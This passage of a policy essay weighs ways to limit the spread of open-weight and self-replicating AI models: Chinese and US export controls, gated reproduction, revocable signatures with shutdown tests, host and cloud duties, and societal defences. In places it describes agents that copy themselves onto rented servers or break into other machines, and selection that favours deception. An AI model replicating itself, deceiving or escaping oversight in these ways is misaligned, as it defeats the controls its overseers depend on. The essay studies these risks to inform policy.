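There are early signs that the US curbs are having an effect. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, might be delayed until 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that if the company lost all its computing abroad, its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of about six months. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and GLM-5.5 was already late. Paul Triolo of the consulting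 firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that it would become clear in 2027 whether Chinese chips could sustain long training runs instead.

The rule leaves users of open models with fewer new ones to choose from. If Chinese developers release models less often, American companies face less competition, and defenders have weaker models to run themselves. Criminals also have to wait longer for a better model.

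### What China may stop exporting

The Chinese government could do more than Washington about new Chinese models, because it can stop their release. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) infers that officials did not consider the release of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open releases had brought Chinese companies attention, investment and users abroad. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy of allowing them, since the state already watches the platforms where dissidents would have to organise. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change it.

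On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed adding AI models to the country's list of restricted exports. According to ChinaTalk, a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

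Only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had reached the second threshold. A developer could stay below it by building a slightly smaller model. The third threshold is much harder to predict, because rankings disagree and the draft doesn't specify which one to use.

The draft is fairly lenient on open releases. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that technology already in the public domain would be exempt and open-source exports would get simpler procedures, such as automatic licences. Foreign customers could still use restricted models through websites and apps. If the company in the example were Chinese and its model large enough, it might need a licence before publishing, but the rules would not apply to a foreign stranger who fine-tuned the model afterwards. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives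 developers a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final.

*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) gives 15 November as the end date of the consultation on the controls. A temporary duty to register exports took effect immediately. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, and this question may be meant to cover open releases.

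Some companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their newest models' ability to attack computer systems. The draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, so it may well have influenced these companies. Alibaba may also want more customers to pay for access. If other developers follow, China could limit the supply of new open models more effectively than an American ban would, but everyone would keep the models they already have.

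### A gate for AI reproduction

Other proposals are concerned with copying itself. They differ mainly in which copies they could reach.

| Proposal | Closed models | Copies on websites or rented servers | Copies on private machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control over reproduction | Yes | If hosts and cloud companies enforce it | Hardly |
| Lineage records and revocable variants | Yes | If the operator checks them | Only if the owner cooperates |
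| Duties on hosts and cloud companies | Adds little | Yes | No |
| Preparing society | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to control reproduction directly. In their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they propose to "gate replication", treat variants of models as genetic material, and change selection so that it no longer favours deception.

The 2021 paper *Robot Evolution* develops a similar idea for robots that evolve. They would reproduce only in a central facility with 3D printers and automated assembly. Its operators could count the offspring, limit how many they made each day, test each one before release, and stop the whole process with a "kill switch". Such a facility would be hard to bypass because building a robot takes parts and a workshop, whereas copying a model takes only a disk. The closest equivalent to this facility in AI is a closed developer's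 data centre, where the developer already decides how many instances run.

For open models, a gate would require someone to approve fine-tunes and merges. Hugging Face holds millions of models, and most of their makers could not pay for a safety review. Whoever ran the gate could also keep out competitors. A defender under attack, as Hugging Face was in July, might have to wait for permission to adapt a model.

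Müller and colleagues reply that waiting is the greater danger. They argue that before Covid-19, scientists already knew every conceivable way a new animal disease could reach people, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. They also argue that usefulness conflicts with control, which gives developers a reason to accept less control than would be safe.

The comparison supports restricting the riskiest activities more than requiring a licence for every copy. If the danger depends on who controls reproduction, as Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a hobbyist's fine-tune poses little evolutionary risk, because a person made it and can decide not to make another, while an agent that sets up its own copies poses more. Boudry and the biologists both support a ban on releasing such agents. The ban would do little harm, since few legitimate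 businesses need one, but it would need an exception for researchers who test self-replication, and it would not stop people willing to break the law.

### Records and signatures

Besides requiring records of descent for high-impact agents, Rana and Singh would allow the agents' release only under fixed limits. An agent could not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. It would have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions, and an independent party would log its riskiest actions. Each variant would also carry a revocable signature.

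They don't explain how revocation would work, but it could work like it does for websites' security certificates. The developer uses a secret key to compute a code, called a signature, from the agent's files. Before starting the agent, a cloud company uses the signature and a matching public key to check that the files are unchanged, then checks whether the signature is on a list of revoked ones. Once the developer adds a variant's signature to the list, every company that checks will refuse to start that variant.

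The stranger's fine-tune would fail such a check because its files have changed. The stranger could sign it with their own key, but cloud companies would have to decide whose signatures to trust. Accepting only large developers' signatures would shut out independent researchers. If the companies accepted anyone's, a signature would at least identify someone to contact. The fourth person could use software at home that skips the check.

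The added cost seems modest for companies that run agents commercially, since many already keep such records to find faults. The records would also help defenders trace which systems share a flaw. Developers may object that a full lineage reveals how they built a product. False entries are also easy to make unless someone compares the weights. Rana and Singh see enforcement as the weak point of the biologists' proposal. With their own thresholds, an auditor would know more exactly what to look for, but a person who wants to release an unrestricted agent won't ask for an audit.

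### Hosts and cloud companies

A law could instead place duties on the businesses that store models and rent out computing. It could require these hosts to verify uploaders, block files that match a list of removed models, and answer complaints by a deadline. There are far fewer hosts than users, so a regulator could check whether the hosts comply. In the example, this would put the first clear duty on someone who still has access to the stranger's version.

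A strict rule for Hugging Face would mainly affect people who want something convenient. Some uploaders would switch to hosts in other countries or to file-sharing networks, and archivists moved thousands of models from Civitai within a short time. Small hosts might close because they couldn't afford the checks. A host that feared fines would probably also remove models that security researchers use, since it can't easily tell researchers from attackers.

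Cloud companies can stop a model that is already running, including one that a self-funding agent has installed on a rented server. The November chip rule already requires data centres to investigate their customers' owners, but only for amounts of computing far larger than the single chip an agent might rent. Identity checks for every rented chip would make it harder for such an agent to start copies, though a person could still let it use their name. The checks would also inconvenience students and small companies, who make up many of the legitimate customers for one or two chips. An agent that breaks into other people's machines, as in the Palisade experiments, would avoid the checks.

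### Preparing for copies that stay

Better defences work against openly released, stolen and distilled copies, without anyone having to find the copies first. They don't require anyone to stop publishing research or models, but someone has to pay for the defences.

Computer security already needs defences against copied models that their developers cannot recall. The House Homeland Security Committee describes a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese security-testing tool run by a DeepSeek model. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Withdrawing the model would not have stopped anyone who already had a copy from using it, but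 repaired software and faster detection might have stopped some of the attacks.

Amodei objects that defence can't always keep up. On Anthropic's website, he argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines, as an example of how long even a fast response takes. Governments can shorten the delay by stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for new diseases. They would have to pay for this every year without knowing whether an attack would come, and it would still protect people less completely than never publishing such a model.
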